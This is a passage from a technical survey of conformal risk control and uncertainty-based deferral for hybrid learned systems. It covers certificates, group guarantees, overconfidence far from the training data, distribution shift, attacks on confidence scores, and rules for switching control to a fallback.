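*Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Xu, Guo and Wei, 2026) combines deferral with prediction sets. The system first decides whether to keep an input. If it does, it outputs every answer whose probability is above a second threshold, instead of a single answer. Lowering that threshold can only add answers to the set, so it never increases the chance of missing the correct one. This restores the monotonic behaviour that conformal risk control needs.

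One version of the method, SCRC-T, assumes only exchangeability. It ranks each new input together with the calibration inputs before deciding which to keep, so the selection treats them all alike. It guarantees a minimum coverage and a maximum risk on kept inputs, both on average, and the system has to recalculate the thresholds for every new input. Xu and colleagues also describe a search for smaller prediction sets, but their theorem doesn't cover the thresholds this search finds.

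The other version, SCRC-I, calculates its thresholds once and keeps them. It assumes independent draws from one distribution, and its limit on the risk holds with probability 1 − δ. It calculates a lower bound on coverage and an upper bound on the loss from kept decisions, averaged over all inputs, then requires the loss bound to be at most α times the coverage bound. Both bounds come from general inequalities that do not tighten when errors are rare. For a target of 1% at 95% coverage, SCRC-I would need about 25,000 labelled examples even with a single fixed pair of thresholds and no errors, while the binomial bound needs 299 kept decisions.

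The experiments used a target risk of 10% and a target coverage of 70%. With δ = 0.05, SCRC-I had an average risk of 9.6% on CIFAR-10 and 9.35% on retinal photographs graded for diabetic eye disease. The prediction sets contained about 2.5 of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and 2.6 of the five disease grades. The CIFAR-10 risk is too close to the target, because with 10,000 calibration images the published rule would allow an observed risk of at most 7.7%. The experiments therefore seem to have used a smaller safety margin than the theorem requires.

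A prediction set can also contain two machines, in which case the scheduler still has to pick one. It could defer whenever the set has more than one member, but the guarantee wouldn't apply to the decisions that remain. For example, sets with one member might miss the right answer 8% of the time and larger sets 2% of the time. If the two were equally common, the average would meet a 5% target, but the scheduler would act only on the one-member sets and be wrong 8% of the time.

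### A joint certificate for risk and coverage

A threshold can meet a risk target by keeping almost no decisions. Yu and Liu (2026), in *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control*, therefore certify an upper bound α on selective risk and lower bounds on coverage and utility. Utility is the value of kept decisions minus the penalty for deferrals. All three bounds hold at once with probability at least 1 − δ.

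The method needs three separate sets of independent data from the same distribution. The first trains the model, the second fixes a grid of m candidate settings, and the third is used only for certification. For each setting, the algorithm calculates an upper bound on the average of g(X) · (ℓ − α), the quantity in the rewritten condition above, and a lower bound on coverage. It returns the setting with the highest certified utility among those that pass both tests, or "infeasible" if none pass.

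The risk bound uses the observed variance of the losses, so it is tighter when losses vary little. It allows losses to take any value in a fixed range, so unlike the binomial bound, it covers partial errors. With a minimum coverage of π, the certification set must have at least 32 ln(32m/δ)/π examples. For m = 35 settings, δ = 0.05 and π = 0.01, this is about 32,000 examples.

Yu and Liu's bound is more general than the binomial bound, but it needs more labelled data when decisions are simply right or wrong. At the scheduler's error rate, with a target of 1% and 35 settings, it needs about 7,200 labelled decisions, while the binomial bound, with δ split over 35 thresholds, would certify the target with 2,000.

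On ImageNet, with 33,000 certification images and a target risk of 5%, the highest coverage the method could certify was 27.5%, 80.5% and 82.9% for three networks of increasing size. A standard bound based only on the range of the losses certified nothing. Yu and Liu's improved version of that bound, which estimates coverage from the data, reached the same three maximums but certified fewer of the stricter settings. At these maximums, the system answered with wide prediction sets.

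In a second task, the network labelled every pixel of a photograph, and the loss was the share of pixels it got wrong. With a target of 10% and 4,000 certification images, the method certified a median coverage of 22.1%, while the bound based on the range of the losses again certified none. On another image dataset with a right-or-wrong loss and only 1,500 certification images, the simpler bound did better by 4.3 percentage points for one network and 10.7 for another. That dataset was too small for Yu and Liu's guarantee to apply.

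### What a poor score costs

All of these certificates hold even if the uncertainty score is poor. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) describes risk control as valid regardless of how well the original model fits the data. The binomial bound uses a count of errors among the kept decisions, and that count is equally valid whether the system chose those decisions by entropy or at random.

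A poor score reduces coverage instead. Component B in the percentile example is wrong about 20% of the time whatever the threshold. With a target of 1%, Learn-then-Test would almost certainly find no threshold that passes, so the system would defer everything.

Differences between reasonable scores are smaller but still matter. Xu and colleagues tried the maximum probability, the margin, entropy and an energy score calculated from the logits. All four met the risk and coverage targets, but entropy and energy gave the smallest prediction sets and the margin gave the largest. In Yu and Liu's pixel-labelling task, entropy did worse than the maximum probability, gaining 15.9 percentage points of certified coverage over the simpler bound, compared with 22.1.

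An operator who requires a certificate therefore has to plan for the case where no threshold qualifies. The scheduler would then send every job to the solver and take 101 ms per decision instead of an average of 6 ms. If the solver can't handle that load, the operator has to collect more labels, improve the component or its score, or accept a higher target error rate. If they change the target after seeing the calibration results, they need fresh labelled data to certify the new target, unless the original δ already covered both.

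## Why confident errors escape the trigger

A certificate limits only the average error rate of the kept decisions, and every error among those decisions is a confident one. These errors may cluster in one type of input and can become much more common when the inputs change.

### A bad group inside a good average

Suppose 1% of the scheduler's kept decisions are wrong, and the operator has a valid certificate for that rate. Suppose also that 4% of the kept decisions concern jobs that read from a remote disk. Such jobs were rare in training, and the learned component treats them like any other job. Its entropy on them is low, but it chooses the wrong machine for 20% of them.

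| | Kept decisions | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote-disk jobs | 40,000 | 8,000 | 20% |
| All other jobs | 960,000 | 2,000 | 0.21% |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1% |

The certificate is correct but of little use to people who run remote-disk jobs. It implies only that their error rate is at most 25%, the rate they would see if every error fell on their jobs.

A stricter threshold can raise the error rate for such a group. Suppose it defers half of the remote-disk jobs but catches only 2,000 of their 8,000 errors, because the component is most confident where it is wrong. The error rate on the rest rises to 6,000 in 20,000, or 30%. If the same threshold defers 60,000 of the other jobs and catches 1,500 of their errors, the overall error rate falls from 1% to 0.71%. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) documents cases where abstaining raises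 average accuracy but widens the gap between groups. Abstention worked well on models that were equally accurate on every group before abstaining.

### Why no method can cover every single input

An operator might want a stronger guarantee, that the chance of error is at most 1% for each input separately. Two papers proved, for prediction sets, that no useful method can guarantee this without assumptions about the distribution.

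*Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) considers methods whose prediction sets contain the right answer with probability at least 1 − ε at almost every input, whatever the distribution. At almost every input that has zero probability of occurring exactly, such a method must include each possible answer with probability at least 1 − ε. If the possible answers are ten machines and ε = 1%, its sets at these inputs contain at least 9.9 machines on average. A method that ignored the input, listing all ten machines 99% of the time and none otherwise, would meet the same guarantee with an average of 9.9. *Distribution Free Prediction Bands* (Lei and Wasserman, 2012) proves the corresponding result for numerical predictions, where the intervals become infinitely long.

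The result also applies to a deferral trigger. Keeping a decision is equivalent to giving a set with one action, and deferring is equivalent to giving the set of all actions. An action that the component did not choose is in the set only if the system defers. To keep the chance of a wrong kept decision below 1% at every input, the system would therefore have to defer at least 99% of the time at almost all inputs.

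Finite data can't rule out a small region of inputs where the right answer is different. If the region contains one input in a million, a calibration set of 1,000 examples has about a 0.1% chance of including any of it, so the data will almost always look the same whether or not the right answer changes there. A method that works for every distribution must allow for that change, and the same argument applies to every possible answer and almost every location.

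This reasoning assumes that exact inputs practically never recur, as with continuous measurements. If the scheduler saw only a few hundred distinct kinds of job, the operator could collect enough examples of each. Alternatively, the operator could assume that the right answer changes smoothly with the input, so that nearby examples are informative. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) note in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* that methods that assume this can approach a per-input guarantee as the amount of data grows. But the assumption can fail, as with the remote-disk jobs, where changing one feature may reverse the right choice.

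An operator also cannot estimate the chance of error at each input and defer where it is high. *Tight Distribution-Free Confidence Intervals for Local Quantile Regression* (2023) describes a result by Barber for yes-or-no outcomes. Without assumptions about the distribution, the average length of confidence intervals for the probability at a single input does not shrink to zero, however much data there is.

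### Guarantees for groups

Barber and colleagues also studied a compromise, a guarantee for every possible group that contains at least a fraction δ of inputs. A crude way to get it is to keep the overall error rate at or below αδ. No group of that size can then have an error rate above α, even if it contains every error. To guarantee an error rate of at most 1% in every group that makes up at least 4% of kept decisions, the operator would need an overall rate of at most 0.04%. Barber and colleagues proved that, for prediction intervals, no method can do essentially better than this.

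Calibration can provide a guarantee for each group if the operator names the groups in advance. Lei and Wasserman note that a group with positive probability supplies repeated observations, so ordinary calibration works inside it. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) lists this as one of several partial ways around the impossibility result. It requires more labelled data. Suppose there are 25 equal groups, and δ, which here means the accepted probability of a false certificate, is split evenly among them. Certifying a 1% error rate at 95% confidence then takes 619 error-free decisions per group, or 15,475 in total, compared with 299 for a single certificate covering all groups together.

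Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, tested group thresholds on three open models with four to eight billion parameters. The models either answered multiple-choice science questions from the ARC Challenge benchmark or abstained. The target was an error rate of at most 10% among answered questions, with 95% confidence. The method arranges the groups in a tree, with all questions at the root and narrower groups below:

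1. Divide δ equally among the groups in the tree.
2. Starting with the narrowest groups, find the loosest threshold for each whose binomial bound meets the target.
3. Calibrate each broader group only on the questions that its narrower groups left unanswered, because it will handle only those in use.
4. For a new question, try the threshold of the narrowest certified group, then the broader ones, and abstain if the question passes none of them.

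The groups were three levels of difficulty. In the table, "over target" is the share of 500 random splits of the data in which the observed error rate on the test half exceeded 10%.

| Model | One threshold: answered | Over target | Group thresholds: answered | Over target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 84.9% | 11.0% | 47.8% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.5% | 9.0% | 47.5% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 29.4% | 9.4% | 8.4% | 3.0% |

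The single threshold missed the target more often than the permitted 5%. Chance variation in the test halves may explain some of this. The rule also picks the loosest passing threshold out of 100, without splitting δ among them or stopping at the first failure, so its guarantee is weaker than claimed. The group version has the same flaw but a wide margin, since Qwen3-4B's average error rate was 1.8% against a target of 10%. That margin is also why it answered so few questions. On MMLU-Pro, a harder benchmark, it answered almost none.

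Separate thresholds helped most when the mix of questions changed. Salem and colleagues calibrated on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, then tested on a mix in which half were hard. The single threshold exceeded the target in 47% of trials for Qwen3-4B, 32% for Llama and 15% for Gemma. Using one threshold per difficulty level, without the tree, reduced these rates to 0%, 0% and 11%.

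These groups came from the model's own confidence, which would not work for the remote-disk jobs because their low entropy would put them among the easy jobs. When Salem and colleagues used a different model's confidence to define difficulty, the single threshold still failed in 31% to 39% of trials and the separate thresholds in 2% to 7%. In general, though, somebody has to suspect that a type of input is a problem before the system can calibrate for it.

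### Certainty far from the training data

Inputs unlike anything in the training data ought to trigger the fallback, but in ReLU networks, a common type, entropy falls as inputs move away from that data. These networks replace negative values in their hidden layers with zero and leave positive values unchanged. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that when an input moves far enough from the data in almost any direction, such a network assigns nearly all the probability to one answer.

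Because each ReLU unit has two straight pieces, the network divides the space of inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions. Within each region, every output is a linear function plus a constant. Now take an input x and multiply it by an ever larger number t. The regions are convex and finite in number, so the ray eventually enters one that it never leaves. From then on, the output for action i is t(vᵢ·x) + aᵢ, where vᵢ and aᵢ are fixed, and the gap between two outputs is

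t(vᵢ − vⱼ)·x + (aᵢ − aⱼ).

Unless (vᵢ − vⱼ)·x is zero, the gap grows without limit. The softmax turns a gap of g into a ratio of eᵍ between the two probabilities, so the probability of the leading action approaches 1 and the entropy approaches 0.

Suppose the scheduler has two actions with outputs 2t and t, where t measures the length of the queue. The outputs differ by t, so the first action has probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).

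| t | Outputs | Probability of the first action | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0 | 50% | 0.693 |
| 1 | 2, 1 | 73.1% | 0.582 |
| 2 | 4, 2 | 88.1% | 0.365 |
| 5 | 10, 5 | 99.3% | 0.040 |
| 10 | 20, 10 | 99.995% | 0.0005 |

If the training data stop at t = 2, they contain no evidence about which action is better at t = 10, yet the component's output has lower entropy there than on any queue in the training data. With an entropy threshold of 0.3, the system would use the fallback at t = 2 and the component's decision at t = 5 and t = 10.

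The theorem applies to networks with ReLU or similar piecewise linear units and a linear output layer. It also requires that no region gives two actions identical linear parts, which Hein and colleagues consider almost certain for a normally trained network, and that inputs can grow without limit. Queue lengths and power demand have no natural ceiling, but pixel values do, so the theorem doesn't directly cover images. The confident answer that the theorem predicts may still be right, but its confidence is no evidence of that.

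Temperature scaling doesn't help, because dividing the outputs by a constant only postpones the effect. With a temperature of 10, the entropy at t = 100 is what it was at t = 10 without scaling. *Know Your Limits* (2020) and *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024) extend the analysis to groups of ReLU networks and show a related problem. Far from the data, a group's predictive entropy settles at a fixed value, so it no longer changes with how unfamiliar the input is. That value can be above zero. For example, if two networks are certain of different actions, the average of their predictions has entropy ln 2.

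Hein and colleagues proposed training the network to be uncertain on noise images, including the nearby variants of each image that produce the highest confidence. This greatly reduced confidence on noise and on images from unrelated datasets, but did not guarantee low confidence on distant inputs. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024) obtained a guarantee in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* by adding an extra class for unfamiliar inputs. The output for this class depends on the squares of the network's internal features, so it eventually outgrows the ordinary outputs. They proved that, for ReLU networks, the extra class has the largest output in the limit as inputs move farther away in almost any direction.

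In the scheduler example, an extra output of 0.1t² would overtake 2t at t = 20. At t = 10 the component would still be almost certain of the first action, so the repair may take effect too far out to help. At t = 30 the network would be almost certain of the extra class, and the entropy over all three outputs would again be close to zero. The system must therefore also defer whenever the extra class has the largest output.

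Rashid and colleagues also note that networks with layer normalisation, which rescales internal values to a fixed range, avoid unlimited confidence because their later outputs stay bounded. The gap between the outputs for two actions can still be large, and a gap of 10 already gives the preferred action a probability of 99.995%.

### Measurements under increasing shift

*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) measured how warning signals deteriorate as conditions move away from the training data. It tested twelve methods that predict a number with a 95% interval, using seven engineering datasets on subjects such as concrete strength and power-plant output. In the table, "soft shift" means that the new inputs were weighted towards one end of the training range. "Hard shift" means that the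 conditions were rare or absent in the training data, such as hotter weather or a new engine fault. The figures give the share of intervals that contained the true value.

| Method | No shift | Soft shift | Worst subgroup, soft shift | Hard shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal prediction | 96% | 89% | 79% | 48% |
| Five networks combined | 96% | 91% | 81% | 60% |
| Conformal Gaussian process | 96% | 94% | 90% | 75% |
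| Weighted conformal prediction | 96% | 95% | 91% | 88% of those answered |

The first three methods always gave an interval. The fourth abstained when it lacked relevant calibration data, which happened on 85% of inputs under hard shift. On the five datasets where the new inputs lay outside the training range, it abstained on 98%. A hybrid with this trigger would have sent almost all of those inputs to the fallback, which is the right response but loses most of the benefit of the learned component. Even then, a few of the intervals it gave were wrong. For concrete older than any in the training data, it gave intervals for only 3% of cases, and just 67% of those contained the true strength.

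The combined networks' fault was easier to repair. Under hard shift, their intervals were too narrow overall but still wider where their errors were larger, with a median rank correlation of 0.65 between width and error. An uncertainty score can thus keep much of its ability to rank errors while the old threshold becomes far too permissive. These experiments tested intervals for numerical predictions, not the entropy of a policy, so the exact figures don't transfer to a scheduler.

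### Repairing the threshold after a shift

Weighted conformal prediction works by reweighting the calibration data. Each calibration input x counts in proportion to

w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x),

the ratio of its probability now to its probability at calibration. Suppose hard jobs made up 10% of the kept decisions at calibration and make up 30% now. Hard examples then get a weight of 3 and easy ones a weight of 0.78. If the component is wrong on 4% of hard jobs and 0.2% of easy ones, reweighting corrects the estimated error rate from 0.58% to 1.34% without any new labels.

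The guarantee requires that the ratio be known and that every type of input that occurs now also occurred at calibration. Uneven weights also reduce the effective sample size, in this case from 1,000 examples to about 690. Lawal and colleagues found that abstentions under soft shift came more from small effective samples than from errors in estimating the ratio. The method abstained on 28% of inputs with the exact ratio and 26% with an estimated one.

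Reweighting also assumes that the right answer for a given input has not changed. If someone replaces a machine with a slower one, the jobs look the same, so all the weights stay at 1, but the old labels are now wrong. Lawal and colleagues had two datasets of roughly this kind, one from an engine with a new fault and one from an air sensor in its first winter. When the method answered, its weighted intervals still contained the true value 97% and 95% of the time, respectively, but no guarantee covered those results.

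Recalibrating the threshold on fresh labels corrects for both kinds of change. When Salem and colleagues switched Qwen3-4B to a prompt that asked for explicit reasoning, the old threshold gave an error rate of 20.3%, twice the target. Recalibrating on examples with the new prompt lowered the error rate to 6.7%, but the share of questions answered also fell, from 67.4% to 36.0%. They also moved Llama from MMLU-Pro to ARC. With 25 labelled ARC questions, they could not certify any threshold. With 50, the model answered 27.7% of questions, and with 500 it answered 70.4%.

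If the system learns promptly whether each kept decision was right, it can use the self-adjusting threshold that Atarmla analysed, but steer it by errors instead of deferrals. Let e_t be 1 if the system keeps decision t and gets it wrong, and 0 otherwise. The rule becomes

τ_{t+1} = τ_t − η(e_t − α).

Only a kept error can lower τ, and the system keeps nothing once τ is negative, so τ never falls below −η. The same sum over T decisions as before then gives

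average of e_t ≤ α + (τ₁ + η)/(ηT).

With a target of 1%, a starting threshold of 0.7, η = 0.05 and 10,000 decisions, kept errors can't exceed 1.15% of inputs, whatever the sequence of inputs. A component that was always wrong and always certain would end up keeping about 1% of its decisions.

The bound is still an average over time, so all the errors may fall on one group. It also requires the correct answer for each kept decision to arrive before the next decision. If feedback arrives 1,000 decisions late, the system could make up to 1,000 errors before the threshold starts to react.

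### Deliberate changes to the confidence

Ordinary calibration data can't represent an attacker who alters inputs to mislead the trigger. Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, showed that small changes to images can lower a network's confidence in its right answers and raise it in its wrong ones. The answers themselves stay the same, so monitoring accuracy alone wouldn't reveal the attack.

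In one test, an attacker without access to the network's internals targeted ResNet50, a standard image classifier. Accuracy stayed at 76.0%, but the selective risk, averaged over all levels of coverage, rose from 7.0% to 45.7%. Random deferral would have given 24%, so using the confidence score was worse than deferring at random. Combining five networks helped somewhat, but the average selective risk still rose from 6.4% to as much as 38.1%.

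The damage was also severe for SelectiveNet, which learns its own rule for when to abstain. One version kept 77.8% of CIFAR-10 images, and an attacker with full knowledge of the network raised the error rate among them from 0.67% to 8.29%. The errors it kept then amounted to 6.45% of all images (77.8% of 8.29%), and the network was wrong on 6.46% of all images, so nearly every error got past the selection rule, compared with about 8% of errors before the attack. This manipulation is difficult in practice because the attacker needs a good idea of which answers are right.

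Adversarial training, which trains a network on deliberately altered inputs, is the usual defence against attacks that change a network's answers. Galil and El-Yaniv found that the standard form gave little protection against attacks on confidence. Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026), in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, therefore designed a version that also protects the entropy score. Their network assigns each class an amount of evidence, and each class's probability is proportional to its evidence plus one. During training, they search for the small changes to an image that most alter this evidence, then penalise the network for the difference.

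In the threat model, an attacker can change each colour value by at most 8 steps on a scale of 0 to 255. A second set of tests limited the total change to the image instead. On CIFAR-10, with basic image augmentation, the new method correctly classified 88.2% of unaltered images and 55.4% of attacked ones. Sournac and colleagues measured the share of all inputs that a system accepts but gets wrong, averaged over all levels of coverage. Under attack, this share was 10.7% for the new method and 11.3% for the best earlier method.

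That improvement is larger than it looks, because a network that is wrong on 44.6% of attacked images would score 9.95% even with a perfect ordering. The earlier method scored 1.5 percentage points above what a perfect ordering would have given it, and the new one scores about 0.75 points above. But good ordering can't make up for so many errors. In a related test that allowed at most 5% of the kept answers to be wrong, three earlier defences could keep only 18% to 26% of attacked images, while the new method kept more.

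Sournac and colleagues also give a bound on how far the entropy can move. If an attack shifts at most a total probability of d from some of the C classes to others, the entropy changes by no more than

d ln(C − 1) − d ln d − (1 − d) ln(1 − d).

With ten classes and d = 0.01, this is 0.078, so the attack can't reverse a decision to keep or defer if the entropy is more than 0.078 from τ. The training makes d smaller in practice but doesn't guarantee any particular limit on it.

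The tests used standard attacks, which try to change the network's answer, so they don't show how reliable the entropy would be against an attacker who targets the entropy itself, as in the 2021 experiments. The threat model is also narrow for a system like the scheduler, where users write the job description and can change it as much as they like. Protection against such users has to come from limits that don't depend on the uncertainty score.

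## Decisions in sequence: accumulating errors and irreversible mistakes

A low error rate per decision is a much weaker promise over a long run of decisions. Call such a run an episode, for instance one task for a robot or one shift for the scheduler. Suppose an episode has 200 decisions, each with a 0.3% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.997²⁰⁰ ≈ 45%.

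Successive decisions usually resemble each other, so their errors are rarely independent. The union bound doesn't require independence, and it limits the share of episodes with at least one error to 200 × 0.3% = 60%. The actual share reaches 60% if no episode contains more than one error. It is only 0.3% if every decision is wrong in each episode that contains an error.

The 0.3% error rate may not hold either, because a wrong decision can put the system in a situation that its training data did not cover. In an extreme case, the component errs on 0.3% of decisions until its first error, then gets every later decision wrong. An episode then contains about 50 wrong decisions on average instead of 0.6. The error rate in use is 25%, even though calibration on decisions made before any error would correctly give 0.3%.

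### Calibrating on whole episodes

An operator can avoid both problems by treating each episode as a single data point. They run the complete hybrid for n independent episodes, count the failures and apply the binomial bound to that count. If none of 299 episodes fails, the failure rate per episode is at most 1% with 95% confidence, regardless of how the decisions within an episode depend on each other.

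The drawback is that 59,800 decisions yield only 299 data points. Certifying single decisions would require more episodes, though. To limit failures to 1% of episodes through the union bound, the operator must show an error rate of at most 0.005% per decision, which takes about 60,000 decisions without an error. The binomial bound requires independent draws, so each of those decisions would have to come from a different episode.

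The operator can also set the threshold τ from whole episodes, by recording the highest score in each of n episodes and taking the k-th smallest of these maxima. If there are no ties, the next exchangeable episode triggers the fallback with probability 1 − k/(n + 1), by the same rank argument as for single inputs. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) uses 19 successful runs per task and sets the threshold to the largest of the 19 maxima, so the next successful run has a 1 in 20 chance of a false alarm. With fewer runs, this method cannot limit that chance to 5%.

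The calibration episodes are all successes, so the limit covers false alarms but not missed failures. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, accept this because collecting failures would endanger the robot and its surroundings. Their robots produce continuous movements, so the system samples a batch of possible actions, sorts them into bins and calculates the entropy across the bins. It totals the entropy and a novelty score separately over the last few steps, and raises an alarm when both totals exceed their thresholds.

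The system raised false alarms in 13% and 16% of successful episodes with the two types of threshold that the guarantee covers, compared with an average permitted rate of 5.5%. The tests included altered conditions, to which the guarantee doesn't apply, and the same episodes both trained the novelty detector and calibrated the thresholds. Two of the five tasks had only ten calibration episodes each, too few to guarantee a false-alarm rate below 1/11, or about 9%.

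### How deferral changes the scores

Calibration episodes may also be misleading if the operator records them with the fallback switched off. Suppose the scheduler runs normally for 100 decisions on average, then enters a state where its entropy is high and takes ten decisions to get out. In records of the component acting alone, 10 decisions in 110 have high entropy, or 9%. If the fallback resolves the problem in one decision, only 1 in 101 has high entropy once deferral is on. A threshold chosen to defer 9% of decisions therefore defers about 1%. The deferral rate can also rise above the target if the fallback leaves the system in states that the component rarely saw in training.

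Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *ReDAct*, an agent that uses two language models. A small, cheap model normally chooses each action, but when it is uncertain, the system defers that single action to a larger model. At each step, the small model writes out its reasoning and then, in a separate call, names one action from a list.

They compared three scores that need only the probabilities of the tokens the small model generates. Mean token entropy averages the entropy across tokens. Sequence probability sums −ln p over the tokens, and perplexity, as they define it, divides that sum by the number of tokens. To test the scores, they ran Qwen3-80B alone for 100 episodes of ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, and had GPT-5.2 judge the 2,411 steps. It marked 856 of them as wrong. Under its instructions, errors were mostly repetition and aimless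 wandering.

The table gives the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong step has a higher score than a randomly chosen right one. A useless score would have an AUC of 0.5.

| Score | Measured on the action | Measured on the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Mean token entropy | 0.710 | 0.596 |
| Sequence probability | 0.704 | 0.682 |
| Perplexity | 0.684 | 0.616 |

Entropy was the best of the three on the action and the worst on the reasoning, so how well an entropy trigger works depends heavily on where the system measures entropy. Even on the action, the wrong step had the lower entropy in 29% of pairs. Twelve other scores, most of which compare several generated answers, took more compute and did worse, with AUCs of at most 0.671.

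Piatrashyn and colleagues chose the threshold to match a budget of five calls to the large model per episode. They ran calibration episodes with the small model acting alone, then picked, from all the observed scores, the one that would have led to an average closest to five calls. In the ALFWorld tests, the uncertainty triggers led to only about 2.9 to 3.7 calls per episode.

They attribute the shortfall to the large model's actions, which change the distribution of the small model's scores at later steps. They consider the effect mild and suggest calibrating in a warm-up run with deferral switched on, updating the threshold until the average number of calls is right. But changed scores can't be the whole explanation, because their random baseline, which ignores the scores and defers with a fixed probability, also made fewer than four calls per episode. Episodes that end sooner could also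 contribute, since they leave less time for calls.

The next table shows the share of tasks completed with Qwen3-80B as the small model. MiniGrid is a grid world where the agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal.

| Task and large model | Small model alone | Random deferral | Deferral by perplexity | Large model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, GPT-5.2 | 68.3% | 77.0% | 80.8% | 78.3% |
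| ALFWorld, Qwen3-480B | 68.3% | 76.0% | 79.0% | 79.3% |
| MiniGrid, GPT-5.2 | 85.5% | 93.0% | 95.0% | 99.0% |
| MiniGrid, Qwen3-235B | 85.5% | 90.0% | 94.0% | 92.5% |

On ALFWorld, deferring about 15% of decisions was enough to match the large model. The 400 episodes cost $16.25 with GPT-5.2 as the fallback, compared with about $45 for GPT-5.2 alone and $9.22 for the small model alone. Most of the gain came from using the large model at all, since random deferral produced 8.7 of the 12.5 percentage points gained in the first row. Deferring by perplexity beat deferring at random in all four rows, but on ALFWorld each gap is only about one standard error.

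Entropy had the best AUC but did no better than perplexity. On MiniGrid, entropy-based deferral completed 93.0% of tasks with either large model. When the large model was GPT-5.2, random deferral completed the same share, though it used 892 calls compared with 765 for entropy. This agrees with the YRC-Bench result that random deferral at a suitable rate is hard to beat.

The timing of the calls may explain part of this. In ALFWorld, most came late in the episode. Piatrashyn and colleagues attribute this to failing episodes, in which the small model becomes more uncertain the longer it follows a bad path. Entropy then rises after the mistake. A late call is tolerable when the agent can walk back to another room, but of little use if the mistake was permanent.

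### When to hand over and when to return

In ReDAct, the small model resumes control after a single deferred action. Other systems switch only after several alarms in a row, as Rotman and colleagues' did, and then keep using the fallback for longer.

Waiting before switching to the fallback reduces needless switches but delays necessary ones. Suppose that at each step the score independently has a 5% chance of exceeding τ in normal operation and an 80% chance once something has gone wrong. Suppose also that the fallback can recover only if it takes over within five steps of when the trouble starts.

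| Alarms in a row before switching | Chance of a needless switch in 200 normal steps | Chance of switching in time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 2 | 38% | 94% |
| 3 | 2.3% | 72% |
| 4 | 0.1% | 49% |

Requiring three alarms instead of two before switching prevents most of the needless switches, but the system then misses the deadline in 28% of emergencies instead of 6%. Waiting helps less than the table suggests because real scores are correlated from step to step. The right number of alarms depends on how quickly a situation becomes unrecoverable, which an entropy score doesn't measure.

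Römer and colleagues measured the same trade-off on their robots. Using one type of threshold, they compared an alarm that goes off only when both the entropy and the novelty score cross their thresholds with one that goes off when either does. Requiring both caught 59% of failures, on average 45% of the way through the time allowed, and flagged 13% of successes. Requiring either caught 93% of failures, on average 20% of the way through, but flagged 57% of successes. Acting on a single step's score flagged most successful episodes and gained little time. Adding up scores from the start of the episode detected failures late, and it detected them largely because failed episodes last longer.

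The scheduler needs a separate rule for returning control to the learned component. With a single threshold of 0.7, entropies of 0.72, 0.68, 0.71, 0.66 and 0.73 would make it switch five times in five steps. If it defers above 0.7 but returns control only below 0.4, it switches once. Control engineers call this gap between the thresholds hysteresis.

Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LazyDAgger*, apply it to robots that call on a human supervisor. They count the supervisor's burden as

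(time per switch × number of switches) + number of supervisor actions.

If switching control between a robot and its supervisor takes as long as five actions, ten interventions of two actions each take as long as 120 actions (10 × 2 × 5 + 20), because every intervention involves a switch in each direction. Two interventions of ten actions each take only as long as 40. In one system, the robot asks for help when a classifier predicts that its action would differ too much from the supervisor's. While the supervisor is in control, the system can measure the actual difference, and it returns control to the robot only when that difference falls below a stricter threshold.

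In three simulated tasks, the method made 60% fewer switches than its predecessor, which used one prediction for switching in both directions. On a physical robot handling fabric, it also made 60% fewer switches and had a 60% higher success rate. The method adds noise to the supervisor's actions during training, so the return rule may not be the only cause of the higher success rate. In a simulated fabric task, it needed fewer switches but more supervisor actions, as expected with longer interventions.

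Switching too quickly can cause failures of its own when the system has momentum. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) explains that alternating between two controllers can make a vehicle unstable even if each is stable by itself. The remedy is a minimum dwell time, during which the system must keep the controller it has just chosen. *Online Switching Control as Learning with Experts* (2026) requires a dwell time longer than

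log κ / log(1/ρ).

Here κ is the factor by which a disturbance may grow just after a switch, and ρ is the factor by which it then shrinks at each step. With κ = 5 and ρ = 0.8, the system must wait at least eight steps for the shrinkage to outweigh the possible growth. But a long dwell time makes the system slow to respond, as *Adaptive Control* (2024) points out, so an emergency handover to the fallback should usually be exempt from the wait. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) replaces the timer with a check of the physical state, and gives control back only when the system is well inside a region known to be safe.

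The simplest rule is to hand control to the fallback for the rest of the episode. This prevents repeated switching, but a single false alarm loses the learned component's benefit for the remaining steps. If 5% of normal steps trigger the fallback, the component makes only 19 decisions on average before the fallback takes over. A threshold based on the highest score in each episode suits this rule better, because it directly limits the share of good episodes that are handed to the fallback.

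All of these rules assume that the fallback can still recover when it takes over. That has to be proved separately for each fallback.

### Conformal policy control

A system can also blend the two procedures at every step. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) starts with a safe policy whose average loss is already acceptable and a new policy that is expected to perform better. The method limits how much more often the new policy may choose a given action than the safe policy does, using the safe policy's records to set the limit.

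If π₀(a) and π(a) are the probabilities that the safe and new policies give to action a, the blended policy chooses a with probability proportional to

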